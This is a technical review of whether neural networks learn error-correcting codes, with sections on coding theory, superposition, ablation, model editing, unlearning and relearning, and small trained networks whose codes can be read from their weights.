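# Learned redundancy in neural networks as error correction, and what it means for unlearning and model editing

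## Error-correcting codes and the claim that networks learn them

Learned redundancy is storage or computation that a neural network acquires in training beyond the minimum it would need if all its parts always worked. A trained network often works almost as well after researchers switch off one of its parts, and knowledge that developers edit or train out of a language model often comes back. One proposed explanation is that training produces something like an error-correcting code, which engineers use to protect data on scratched discs and noisy radio links. On this view, the network spreads information over many parts, and the surviving parts make up for the damaged ones. This matters for correcting facts in a model or deleting private or dangerous knowledge from it, because information stored in a code can survive damage to part of the code.

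### A code with five copies

A code is a way of writing a message with extra symbols, so that a receiver can still work out the message after some symbols are lost or changed. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2019) point out in *Essential Coding Theory* that English also has enough built-in redundancy for listeners to understand speakers with different accents.

The simplest code repeats the message. If the message is a single bit and the sender writes it five times, 0 becomes 00000 and 1 becomes 11111. Each of these strings is a codeword, the pattern that stands for one message. The rate of the code, which is the number of message symbols divided by the number of symbols sent, is 1/5. Its distance, the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ, is 5.

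Transmitted symbols can be damaged by erasures or errors. An erasure is a symbol that the receiver knows is lost, which textbooks mark with a question mark. The five-copy code can recover from any four erasures, because the one remaining copy, as in 0????, is enough to identify the message. An error is a symbol that has changed without the receiver knowing. The receiver can correct any two errors by taking a majority vote, so if 00000 arrives as 01010, it is still decoded as 0. Three errors make the vote wrong, so if 00000 arrives as 01011, it is decoded as 1.

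In general, a code with distance *d* can recover from any *d* − 1 erasures, or from (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so it can correct roughly twice as much damage when the damaged positions are known. The two closest codewords differ in *d* places. If *d* − 1 of those places are erased, the remaining one still tells the codewords apart. If the changes are unmarked, changing half of the *d* places is enough to produce a string as close to the wrong codeword as to the right one.

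A decoder is a procedure that recovers the message from a damaged codeword. Majority voting is one example. A more general decoder compares the received string with every codeword and picks the one that differs from it in the fewest places.

These guarantees cover the worst case, in which the damage may fall anywhere. If the damage is random instead, and each copy flips independently with probability *p*, a majority vote among five copies fails about 0.9 percent of the time when *p* is 0.1 and about 32 percent of the time when *p* is 0.4. With 101 copies, the failure rate drops to about 2 percent at *p* = 0.4 but is about 98 percent at *p* = 0.6. Adding copies makes the change at *p* = 1/2 more abrupt. That point is the decoding threshold, the amount of damage beyond which recovery fails. *Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes (A Survey)* defines it as the worst level of noise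 at which decoding still succeeds with probability approaching 1 as codewords grow longer. *LDPC Code Design for Distributed Storage* (2017) applies the idea to stored data, where the threshold separates conditions that permit reliable storage from those that do not. The threshold depends on the code, the decoder and the kind of damage. If the copies went blank instead of flipping, a receiver with enough of them could recover the message at any erasure rate below 1.

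Copying bits is also less efficient than adding checks that combine them. The Hamming code turns four message bits into seven by adding three check bits, each of which records whether the sum of three message bits is odd or even. It has distance 3 and rate 4/7, while writing each bit three times gives the same distance at a rate of 1/3. Each message bit appears only once in the Hamming code, and the check bits provide the protection. A network could therefore be redundant in a way that a search for duplicates would miss.

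With five copies, changing the majority vote takes three overwritten copies, but destroying the stored information takes all five. Suppose 0 is stored as 00000 and someone overwrites three copies, leaving 11100. The vote is now 1, but a reader who knows which three positions changed can ignore them and recover the 0 from the other two. Restoring any one of the three also returns the vote to 0, whereas 11111 would need three changes. Because 11100 and 11111 both give a vote of 1, someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether the original information has been destroyed.

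*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) gives an unusually clean example of the difference, using a memory system that stores several facts as a sum of vectors. Subtracting one fact's contribution deletes that fact. Correct recall of the fact then fell from 82.5 percent to 4.3 percent, where guessing would score 3.8 percent. A reading taken from the memory alone scored 3.5 percent, which confirmed that the fact was absent from the store and not "merely outvoted". The designers could do this because they knew exactly what each fact had added to the sum, which nobody knows for the weights of an ordinary trained network.

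### Transformers and the ways researchers alter them

Most of the evidence about large networks comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, usually earlier ones. The MLP is a block of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the current vector and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the residual stream, so a later layer receives the sum of everything before it (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*). After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for each possible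 next token. The weights are the numbers that training sets once for all inputs, and the activations are the values that the network computes from them on a particular input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) supplied much of the vocabulary for describing activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the gender of a word, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Superposition means representing more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which an active feature produces a faint false signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

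*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. One feature pushes the number up, the other pushes it down, and the network reads each with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If only one feature is active, the reading is exact. If both are active, they cancel and both readings fail. When each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, the expected error is 2*p*². A network that used the number for only one feature and dropped the other would have an expected error of *p*. For features that are active 1 percent of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The ReLU is essential because the best linear reading recovers only half of the variance, however rare the features are.

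Superposition is in one sense the opposite of redundancy, since it saves space but creates noise, and an error-correcting code uses extra space to remove noise. Error correction is still relevant to superposition because a network that packs its features tightly needs some way to keep the interference from building up.

Ablation removes a network component's output, or replaces it with an average or with its value on another input, to see what changes. Model editing changes a few weights in a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, so that the result is indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely, for any change to a trained model that makes it lose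 chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Relearning is the return of that knowledge with further training.

In the five-copy example, an edit only has to alter enough copies to change the vote, while strict unlearning has to remove the knowledge from all five. Yoon and colleagues similarly write that editing methods overwrite a behaviour but leave the influence of the data in place. The retrained model they compare against is also useful for judging relearning. A never-trained baseline, a comparable model that never saw the knowledge, shows how quickly a model learns it with no remnant to build on.

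### Three claims under one name

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) states the coding hypothesis outright in a section headed "Deep networks learn error correcting codes". The paper concerns networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. In the deeper networks, neurons in the second layer repeat a computation from the first layer, and the repetition reduces errors in the final answer.

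Wolfram, in *Error-correcting codes*, a note to the book *A New Kind of Science*, observes that the known families of codes tend to rest on special mathematical structures that seem unlikely to occur in anything like a brain. This is a reason to doubt that networks learn the textbook codes, but a useful code can be less orderly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network of 50 neurons to compute 100 functions and found that it represented each input feature with a codeword of five to seven neurons, which its output weights decoded.

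People who say that a network corrects errors can mean at least three different things. The activation claim is that later layers correct disturbed activations during a single forward pass, the run from input to output. The component claim is that attention heads and neurons back each other up, so losing one does limited harm. The weight claim is that the weights hold several copies of the same knowledge. None of these claims implies another. For example, a network could store each fact only once and still correct disturbed activations, or store many copies of a fact without having any layers that correct errors.

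| Claim | Codeword | Noise | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation claim | The pattern of activations that stands for a set of active features | Interference, or a disturbance that an experimenter adds | The later layers |
| Component claim | The contributions of several components to the same answer | The ablation of some of those components | The later components and the final sum, which combine what remains |
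| Weight claim | The places in the weights that each hold the fact | An edit, or an unlearning procedure | The forward pass, which draws on the surviving copies |

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the activation claim in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They propose that the layers of a language model move disturbed activations toward regions that produce coherent text. A decoder has to suppress interference while preserving the features, so robustness to disturbance is not enough to establish this claim. A layer that shrank every difference between activations would look very robust, but it would erase the features along with the interference.

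Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turn that requirement into a measurable prediction. They suppose that the later layers respond to a disturbance **v** according to a sum of terms *w*ᵢ|**f**ᵢ · **v**|^*p*, where each **f**ᵢ is a direction and each *w*ᵢ is the network's sensitivity to it. If the network is equally sensitive to two directions, a disturbance split evenly between them has 2 × (1/√2)^*p* times the effect of an equally large disturbance along one of them. This ratio is 1 when *p* = 2, so the network treats mixtures and pure directions alike. When *p* is above 2, the mixture has less effect, as it should if later layers let features through and dampen everything else. The activation claim therefore predicts an exponent above 2 for feature directions and about 2 for random ones. An exponent of 2 for both would be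 evidence against the claim, as would disturbances that passed through the later layers undiminished whatever their direction.

If the component claim is right, removing a component together with its backups should do much more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each one separately, just as a message stored in several copies can be decoded until the last copy is erased. If the two amounts were equal, there would be no sign of backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that for one task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, joint removal did 1.9 times the summed damage of the separate removals.

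Ahmad and colleagues raise a different objection, based on self-repair, in which a model's output partly recovers after an ablation because other components' contributions change. They argue that the supposed backups already oppose the component in the intact model, before it is removed, and that their contribution changes nearly linearly as its signal weakens. Their activity in the intact model would not by itself rule out a code, since a majority vote is also a fixed rule that operates whether or not anything is damaged. The nearly linear response is harder to reconcile with a code. A decoder restores the whole message up to a threshold of damage and fails beyond it, whereas a proportional response restores the same share of the loss at every level of damage. A proportional response would therefore support compensation but not coding.

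The clearest evidence against the weight claim would be an edited or unlearned model that took as long to relearn a fact as a never-trained baseline, even though only one place in its weights had been changed. That would suggest the change had removed the only copy. Fast relearning is much harder to interpret. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks small enough for them to read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. One common unlearning method stopped the networks from recognising a target pattern but left the weights that encoded it almost unchanged. Further training then tended to reverse the small change. A single, slightly altered copy would recover in the same way, so the return of a fact is not enough to support the weight claim without evidence that separate places each hold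 it.

### Where the analogy strains

Ablating a head differs from a true erasure. In coding theory, an erased position is marked with a question mark, a symbol outside the normal alphabet, so the decoder can ignore that position. A transformer has no such marker for an ablated head. Later layers receive a sum in which the head's output has been replaced by zero or another ordinary value.

Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron's activation to zero can be a misleading way to remove its signal. Suppose a neuron that helps a model judge statements has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. They place any replacement value *v* on a scale λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ, where *m* is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the false-statement activation minus the true-statement one. The normal value for "true" is then at +1, the midpoint at 0 and the normal value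 for "false" at −1. Setting this neuron to zero puts it at −4, so an experimenter who meant to remove its signal has instead injected four times the usual signal for "false". Replacing the activation with an average, or with its value on another input, also puts the neuron at a point on the scale that the experimenter did not choose.

The number of parts removed before a capability fails can therefore fit different amounts of redundancy, depending on whether ablations act as erasures or errors. For a network, distance means the smallest number of parts whose removal makes a capability fail. A capability that fails after three removals behaves like a code with distance 3 if ablations act as erasures, but a code with distance 5 could fail at the same point if they act as errors.

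Networks also use graded values rather than bits, so an activation can be slightly off, and under superposition nearly all of them are. *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Roth, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies codes over real numbers for analog hardware, where errors up to some size δ are tolerable and errors above a larger size Δ need to be located. A code's distance gives the number of large errors it can handle, but not how large they must be to stand out from the small ones. The paper determines this using the height profile, which measures how unequal the entries of a codeword can be. A code that stores five copies of a real value has equal entries, which gives a ratio Δ/δ of 4. It can locate two large errors if each is greater than 4δ, but it offers no such guarantee for errors between δ and 4δ. A network's robustness likewise depends on both how many parts move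 and how far each one moves, and a single distance leaves out how far.

Relearning also differs from decoding because it can add information. Guruswami and colleagues explicitly assume that the receiver knows the code in advance but otherwise has only what came through the channel. Retraining an unlearned model supplies new data, and if those data contain the forgotten fact, its return may show only that the model can learn. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which the new training examples do not overlap with the forgotten examples being tested. Recovery in this setup is better evidence that something survived unlearning, although related examples can still supply part of the answer. The comparison with a never-trained baseline is still necessary in both cases.

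Finally, engineers choose a code for a particular kind of noise. Guruswami and colleagues consider four message bits, each written three times and decoded by majority vote. This code is guaranteed to correct only one error if errors can fall anywhere, but it can correct up to four if no block of three contains more than one. Ordinary training exposes a network to interference whenever several features are active at once, but not usually to the loss of a head or to an edited weight. Protection against interference would therefore be useful during training, while protection against ablation and editing would have to come from some other source or arise as a by-product.

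## Theoretical reasons for training to produce error correction

Engineers add redundancy to a radio link because the link loses symbols, but language models run on chips that almost never make mistakes, so a neuron in a trained network gives practically the same output every time it receives the same input. Redundancy also takes up neurons and weights that the network could use for something else, so training should remove it unless it brings some benefit. It could help by protecting the network against two kinds of noise, namely interference between features and the noise that some training methods add on purpose. A Bayesian argument for redundancy also exists, and it requires no actual noise. Older work shows how to build reliable networks from unreliable parts, which proves that networks that use error-correcting codes can exist, but not that training would find one.

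### Interference between features

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that networks need error correction even on perfect hardware. They start with the task of computing the AND of every pair among *m* yes-or-no features, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 in the other three cases. Giving each pair its own neuron takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 neurons, or about 50 million for 10,000 features.

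If only a few features are active at a time, the network needs far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and make it fire when at least two of them are active. The network reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging the neurons connected to both features. Other active features make some of these neurons fire wrongly, but this is rare and the averaging keeps the effect small. The number of neurons needed then grows only as a power of the logarithm of *m*. If the input features themselves overlap in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of *m*.

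Errors can grow when one such layer feeds another. Suppose two features are active and interference raises the value read for each from 1 to 1.1. The AND neuron then outputs 1.1 + 1.1 − 1 = 1.2, doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2. If every layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, more than half the distance between "inactive" and "active". Hänni and colleagues prevent this buildup by alternating computing layers with correction layers.

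A correction layer removes small amounts of interference by rounding. It reads every feature and writes each active one as a pattern of +1s and −1s on that feature's own random set of neurons. Each set has about √(*d*/*s*) neurons, where *d* is the layer's width and *s* is the largest number of features active at once. A layer of 10,000 neurons with up to four active features would use about 50 neurons per feature. Without interference, each neuron's total would be a whole number, so a staircase-shaped function built from ReLUs moves any total within 1/3 of a small whole number to exactly that number. For example, 1.2 becomes 1.

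In terms of coding theory, the pattern is the codeword and the layer is the decoder. Below a certain level of incoming interference, the layer removes all of it, and the only interference left is a small, fixed amount from overlaps among the new patterns. Above that level, some neurons round to the wrong number. This decoding threshold differs from the proportional compensation that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

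In this construction, error correction saves more in width than it adds in depth. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network with twice the depth of a circuit *m* gates wide can imitate it with a width of about *m*^(2/3), multiplied by *s*² and some logarithmic factors. For a circuit a million gates wide, *m*^(2/3) is 10,000. Half of the network's layers only remove errors, but they allow it to be much narrower than the circuit.

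To preserve the features, the correction has to treat their directions differently from other directions. When there are more features than dimensions, the features usually fill the whole space, so the correction cannot just filter out directions that carry no features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim express this limit through the exponent *p* in their formula for a network's response to a disturbance. With *p* = 2, the response can single out at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, which is too few under superposition. The network needs a response that depends on the size of each feature's reading, so that it removes small readings and keeps large ones. Rounding does this by sending 0.2 to 0 and 1.2 to 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then looked for such a response in six language models.

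The amount of interference in a network depends partly on geometry. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives an exact lower limit for linear readouts that register each feature at full strength. If *F* features share *d* dimensions, the average squared false signal between two features is at least (*F* − *d*)/(*d*(*F* − 1)). For three features in a plane, the limit is 1/4, so a typical false signal is half as large as a real one. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 0.0009, and a typical false signal is 0.03 times as large as a real one.

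Randomly chosen directions came within 0.05 percent of this limit. Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 published sets of directions from trained models, most of them produced by sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features. All 40 had more interference than random directions, and the worst was 20 percent above the limit. Training therefore does not seem to arrange features to minimize interference, although the candidate features may not be the ones the models use.

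False signals of 0.03 add up when many features are active. With 20 active features, the total is about 0.13 if the signs are random, because the signals largely cancel, and 0.6 if they all have the same sign. The number of dimensions needed to keep the total below a fixed level is therefore proportional to the number of active features, *k*, in the typical case and to *k*² in the worst case.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on how many dimensions a layer needs to store *m* features if a linear readout has to work for every possible combination of *k* active ones. Up to constants, *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough and *k*² log(*m*/*k*)/log *k* are necessary. The number of stored features can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the layer, but doubling the number of active ones takes roughly four times as many dimensions.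 A decoder that can use any method needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. Giving each linear readout a bias and an activation function does not close this gap.

The typical case needs far fewer dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a vector must be for a single layer to read all pairwise ANDs from it, when both the feature directions and the set of active features are random. The paper considers two ways of setting each unit's firing threshold and two standards of success: the expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero, or the probability that every output is right approaches one. When the number of features *m* is vastly larger than the number active *k*, the widths required for the four combinations approach 2, 4, 8 and 16 times *k* log *m*. For a million features with ten active, where log *k* is not negligible, the paper's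 leading-order formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions for half a trillion ANDs. The two standards require different widths because each feature appears in many pairs, so one badly misread feature can make many ANDs wrong at once. This raises the expected number of errors even if such misreadings are rare.

Each unit in this setup outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it removes interference as it computes. However, Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector and give every AND its own unit. A network with a unit for every output could correct errors this way without separate correction layers. Hänni and colleagues need those layers because their networks share neurons among many outputs.

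These results may not apply to real models, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their way of looking at networks could be "thoroughly confused". The theorems assume that features are binary and that few are active at once, and they describe what happens as networks grow very large. The one-layer result, for example, contains the eighth power of log *m*, which for 10,000 features is already about 50 million, as many neurons as the simple method uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a construction by Adler and Shavit that chains layers through a different routing scheme, so a separate rounding layer is not the only solution. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues prove that random weights already allow a linear readout of all the ANDs, but they have no similar result for the correction layer. In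 the toy network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, even superposition depended on the loss function, and under the standard squared loss the network ignored half of the features.

If the argument is right, it mainly supports the activation claim, but it also supports the component claim to some extent. A feature spread across 50 neurons loses only 2 percent of its signal when one of them disappears. Protection against interference would therefore also give some protection against ablation, even though ordinary training never removes a neuron. It would not create a second copy of a fact in the weights.

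### Noise during training

Dropout sets a random selection of neurons to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single one. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) calculates how much information can get through a network when neurons are dropped this way, with and without redundancy.

With dropout rate *D*, a single neuron's value reaches the next layer with probability 1 − *D*, and otherwise the next layer receives a zero. If the neuron never uses zero as an ordinary value, a zero always means the value was dropped. Dropout then produces erasures, and a fraction 1 − *D* of the information gets through on average. Reserving zero reduces the neuron's capacity only slightly. A neuron with 256 possible values would still have 255, which can carry 7.994 bits instead of 8.

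No coding scheme can do better than this. Replacing each mark with a zero turns a channel that marks its erasures into dropout, so dropout cannot carry more information than that channel, whose limit is also a fraction 1 − *D*. A whole layer that can carry an amount *C* without dropout can carry about *C*(1 − *D*) with it.

Now suppose the information has to pass through *N* layers with dropout. Without redundancy, each layer destroys a fraction *D* of the information that is left, so *C*(1 − *D*)^*N* reaches the end. With redundancy, the network puts only *C*(1 − *D*) of information into each layer and uses the remaining capacity for check symbols. The next layer fills in the missing values and writes a new codeword, so the losses do not accumulate and about *C*(1 − *D*) reaches the end.

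With *D* = 0.1 and *N* = 10, the network without redundancy delivers 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of *C*, and the network with redundancy delivers 0.9 of *C*. The advantage comes entirely from depth, since both networks deliver 0.9 of *C* with a single dropout layer. With 50 layers, the network without redundancy delivers only 0.005 of *C*.

Marshall and Kirchner prove the limit for one layer. Extending it to many layers assumes that each layer can decode and re-encode its input in addition to its other computation. Reserving zero to mark dropped neurons is also unrealistic for ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The next layer often cannot distinguish a dropped neuron from an inactive one, so some losses would act more like errors than erasures. However, Marshall and Kirchner did train a deep network on a simple task, and it preserved information through repeated dropout, so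 training can find at least a basic version of such a code.

For a model trained without dropout, *D* is 0 and both formulas give *C*. Redundancy would then use up capacity without any benefit, so this argument predicts a dense code with no redundancy. If such a model is redundant, something else, such as interference, must explain it. Marshall and Kirchner found some redundancy in an image network trained without dropout, mostly in its early and late layers. They inferred it from how quickly the variance of the activations falls off from the strongest pattern to the weaker ones. In the early layers, though, the redundancy could come from the images, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

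Even when training uses dropout, the resulting protection would be suited to that kind of noise. Dropout removes individual neurons at random, so a code that handles it may not survive the removal of a whole attention head or of neurons that a researcher has selected as the most important. Dropout also doesn't alter the weights, so it does not directly train the network to keep extra copies of a fact that would protect against an edit.

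### A Bayesian preference for tolerant programs

In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet gives a reason why learning would favour error correction even if no errors occur. The argument comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. The theory applies to models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour.

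Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every parameter setting according to how well it fits the data. If two solutions fit equally well, the one surrounded by more settings that also fit well gets more total probability. The theory measures this with the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount δ of the best shrinks roughly as δ^λ, so a smaller λ means a larger volume of settings that fit well. With *n* training examples and a loss of *L* per example, the theory scores a solution by approximately *nL* + λ log *n*, where lower is better. In simple models, each parameter that affects the output adds 1/2 to λ and the others add nothing, so preferring a small λ means preferring fewer parameters that affect the output. This is the usual understanding of Bayesian simplicity.

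Murfet shows that this understanding is incomplete by analyzing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads a program from a tape and runs it. Suppose that each time the machine reads a particular symbol of a correct program, it has a small probability *h* of misreading it. For an ordinary symbol, the loss grows in proportion to *h*² as *h* rises from zero. By Murfet's lemma, the loss grows more slowly if the program still gives the right answer after some number of misreadings. The more misreadings the program tolerates, the higher the power of *h* at which the loss starts to grow, and this power is at least 3 if the program tolerates one misreading.

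With a higher power, *h* can be larger for the same loss. The loss stays below one millionth for *h* up to about 0.001 if the loss is *h*², and up to about 0.01 if it is *h*³. The symbol's contribution to λ falls from 1/2 to at most 1/3. With a million training examples, this difference makes the solution about 10 times as probable for each protected symbol, other things being equal. If the contributions add up, including one extra symbol for error correction would not raise λ as long as it protected at least three others.

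*Programs as Singularities* (2025) develops the idea more formally. It shows that error correction while a program runs makes many of the low-order terms vanish, which puts upper limits on the learning coefficient.

The errors in this argument serve only to measure how much room there is around a solution, so it does not matter that real chips are reliable. But tolerating misreadings is different from tolerating edits. Murfet notes that a program can correct errors by running several times and taking a majority vote. With three runs, a misreading in one does no harm. If someone changes the symbol on the tape, however, all three runs use the wrong symbol and the vote fails. The program corrects errors without storing a second copy of anything, so the argument offers little support for the weight claim.

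It is also unclear whether the argument applies to neural networks. Murfet cautions that nobody knows whether training them favours this kind of error correction, or how closely training resembles Bayesian learning. The essay suggests backup heads, attention heads that take over when another head fails, as a possible example. But the essay analyzes one program symbol at a time, whereas a network's weights are continuous and training adjusts them together.

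### Networks with built-in codes

The idea of correcting errors inside a computation goes back to the early days of computing, when hardware was unreliable. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, based on lectures at the California Institute of Technology, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could produce reliable results if any of its parts might fail. One of his answers was to run three copies of a computation and pass their outputs to a "majority organ", which returns the value that at least two of them share.

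The majority organ can fail too. Suppose each input is wrong with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the organ reverses its output with probability *e*. If *a* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.01, the output is wrong 3.7 percent of the time, less often than any single input. If *e* is 0.2, the output is wrong about 22 percent of the time, more often than any single input. The method only works if *e* is below 1/6. Even then, repeated voting cannot bring the error rate below *e*, because the last organ can always fail.

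*Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan et al., 2022) distinguishes error correction, in which reliable parts repair a damaged message, from fault tolerance, in which the parts making the repairs are also unreliable. A language model on a modern chip needs only error correction to deal with interference, because its neurons compute their outputs almost exactly. Dropout during training is closer to the fault tolerance problem if it also affects the neurons that do the correcting.

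Zlokapa and colleagues prove that neural networks can be fault-tolerant even when their connections sometimes fail and their neurons add random noise to their outputs. As long as both kinds of noise stay below fixed thresholds, a network can carry out a computation of any length with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Replacing *N* perfect logic gates takes on the order of *N* log(*N*/ε) noisy neurons, where ε is the acceptable probability of error.

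Simple copying does not achieve this when the noise is graded. Majority voting makes errors in bits exponentially rarer as the number of copies grows, but averaging *N* noisy values reduces the noise only by a factor of √*N*, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 copies. Zlokapa and colleagues use a code modelled on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that help represent an animal's location. The code represents a value by its position in each of several repeating cycles of different lengths.

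Whole numbers illustrate the idea. The remainders of 23 after division by 3, 5, 7 and 11 are 2, 3, 2 and 1. If the number is known to be below 105, any three of these remainders identify it, so the code can lose any one of them. In the network, the decoder checks every possible value against all the cycles and picks the best match. Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that a network with ten cycles and 3,000 copies of each could tolerate the failure of about 70 percent of its connections. They put the failure rate in biological neurons at around 50 percent.

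*CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness exactly for a single neuron. The neuron's inputs are +1 or −1, and it outputs +1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. An erasure replaces an input with 0, and an error reverses its sign. The neuron is robust to *t* erasures and *s* errors if its output stays correct for every combination of input values, no matter which *t* inputs are erased and which *s* others are reversed. An error moves an input twice as far as an erasure does (from +1 to −1 instead of to 0), so it counts as two erasures, as in ordinary codes.

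In one example, Raviv and colleagues consider a neuron that outputs the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃, where each input is 1 or −1 and zero counts as positive. For the inputs 1, −1 and 1, the sum is −1, so the output should be −1. If *x*₂ is lost, the sum becomes 0 and the output is wrong. They add a fourth input equal to the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, which is a parity check. The sum is then always +2 or −2, so losing any one input leaves its sign unchanged. Flipping the sign of one input can still make the output wrong, because it can change the sum from −2 to 0. Duplicating all three inputs would also protect against the loss of one, but it would take six inputs instead of four.

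Raviv and colleagues also prove that a neuron cannot be robust without redundancy. Unless a neuron always gives the same output, there must be two inputs that differ in only one position and produce different outputs. If that position is lost, the two inputs become identical, so the neuron gives the same output for both and is wrong for one of them.

In all of these designs, people chose the code. Raviv and colleagues leave training unchanged and add the check inputs separately, so their results do not show that training would produce such a code by itself. They do mention that ordinary networks tend to have some natural fault tolerance, which one conjecture attributes to networks having more neurons than they need. In that case, redundancy might persist because it does the network little harm, and we would not need to assume that training selected it for correcting errors.

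## Small trained networks whose internal codes can be read

In a small enough network, researchers can inspect every weight to find out whether training has produced a code that nobody designed. The clearest case is Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, which has about 10,000 weights and computes 100 functions with 50 neurons.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The network receives 100 numbers and should output the ReLU of each. Each input is zero 98 percent of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so two inputs are nonzero on average. A single layer of 50 ReLU neurons connects the inputs to the outputs. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so a network that gave each input its own neuron would have to leave out half of the inputs.

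When trained with squared error as the loss, the network computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the other 50. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. Ignoring half of the functions would have given 28 times the loss under this measure. Training with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly, so the effect is not specific to the fourth power.

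Linda and Phil, in a post about toy models of superposition, explain why squared error doesn't favor sharing neurons between features. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely features is active, with value 1, and the network must reconstruct all three from two stored numbers. If it stores two features exactly and drops the third, the error is 1 whenever the third is active, so the expected squared error is 1/3. Alternatively, it can give the features three directions 120 degrees apart. The best linear readout then returns 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the others. All three outputs are off by 1/3, so the squared errors also add up to 1/3. If the loss uses fourth powers instead of squares, dropping a feature still gives an expected error of 1/3, but sharing gives only 3 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/27.

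The same limit applies to the 50-neuron network. Its outputs are weighted sums of 50 neuron values, so they can vary in at most 50 independent directions, whatever the neurons compute. With 100 independent and equally common functions, any choice of 50 directions loses about half of the squared variation, and computing one function per neuron loses no more than that. Language models train on cross-entropy rather than either of these losses. Cross-entropy penalizes assigning low probability to the correct token, and it separated the features most clearly in Linda and Phil's smallest networks.

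The code is visible in the input weights, which fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. The neurons that receive a large weight from a feature form its codeword. Every codeword has five to seven neurons, and every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a single feature is active and positive, the neurons in its codeword fire and the small negative weights keep the others silent.

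To check that the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto the codeword of another feature, using pairs whose codewords had the same number of neurons. For every such pair, the second feature's output was the strongest.

The output weights almost exactly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Their cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 would mean they differed only in scale. Replacing the trained output weights with the pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15 percent. Because the codewords overlap little, this decoder reads each feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

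Given the list of codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it and the scale of the decoder. A network built from these three numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then replaced the codewords too. Random codewords of five neurons gave 1.90 times the trained loss. When the code was regular, with every neuron in the same number of codewords, and the codewords overlapped as little as possible, the loss fell to 1.12 times the trained loss. The particular codewords that training found are therefore not important, as long as the code is regular and the overlaps are small. The remaining difference in loss comes from variation among the individual weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand.

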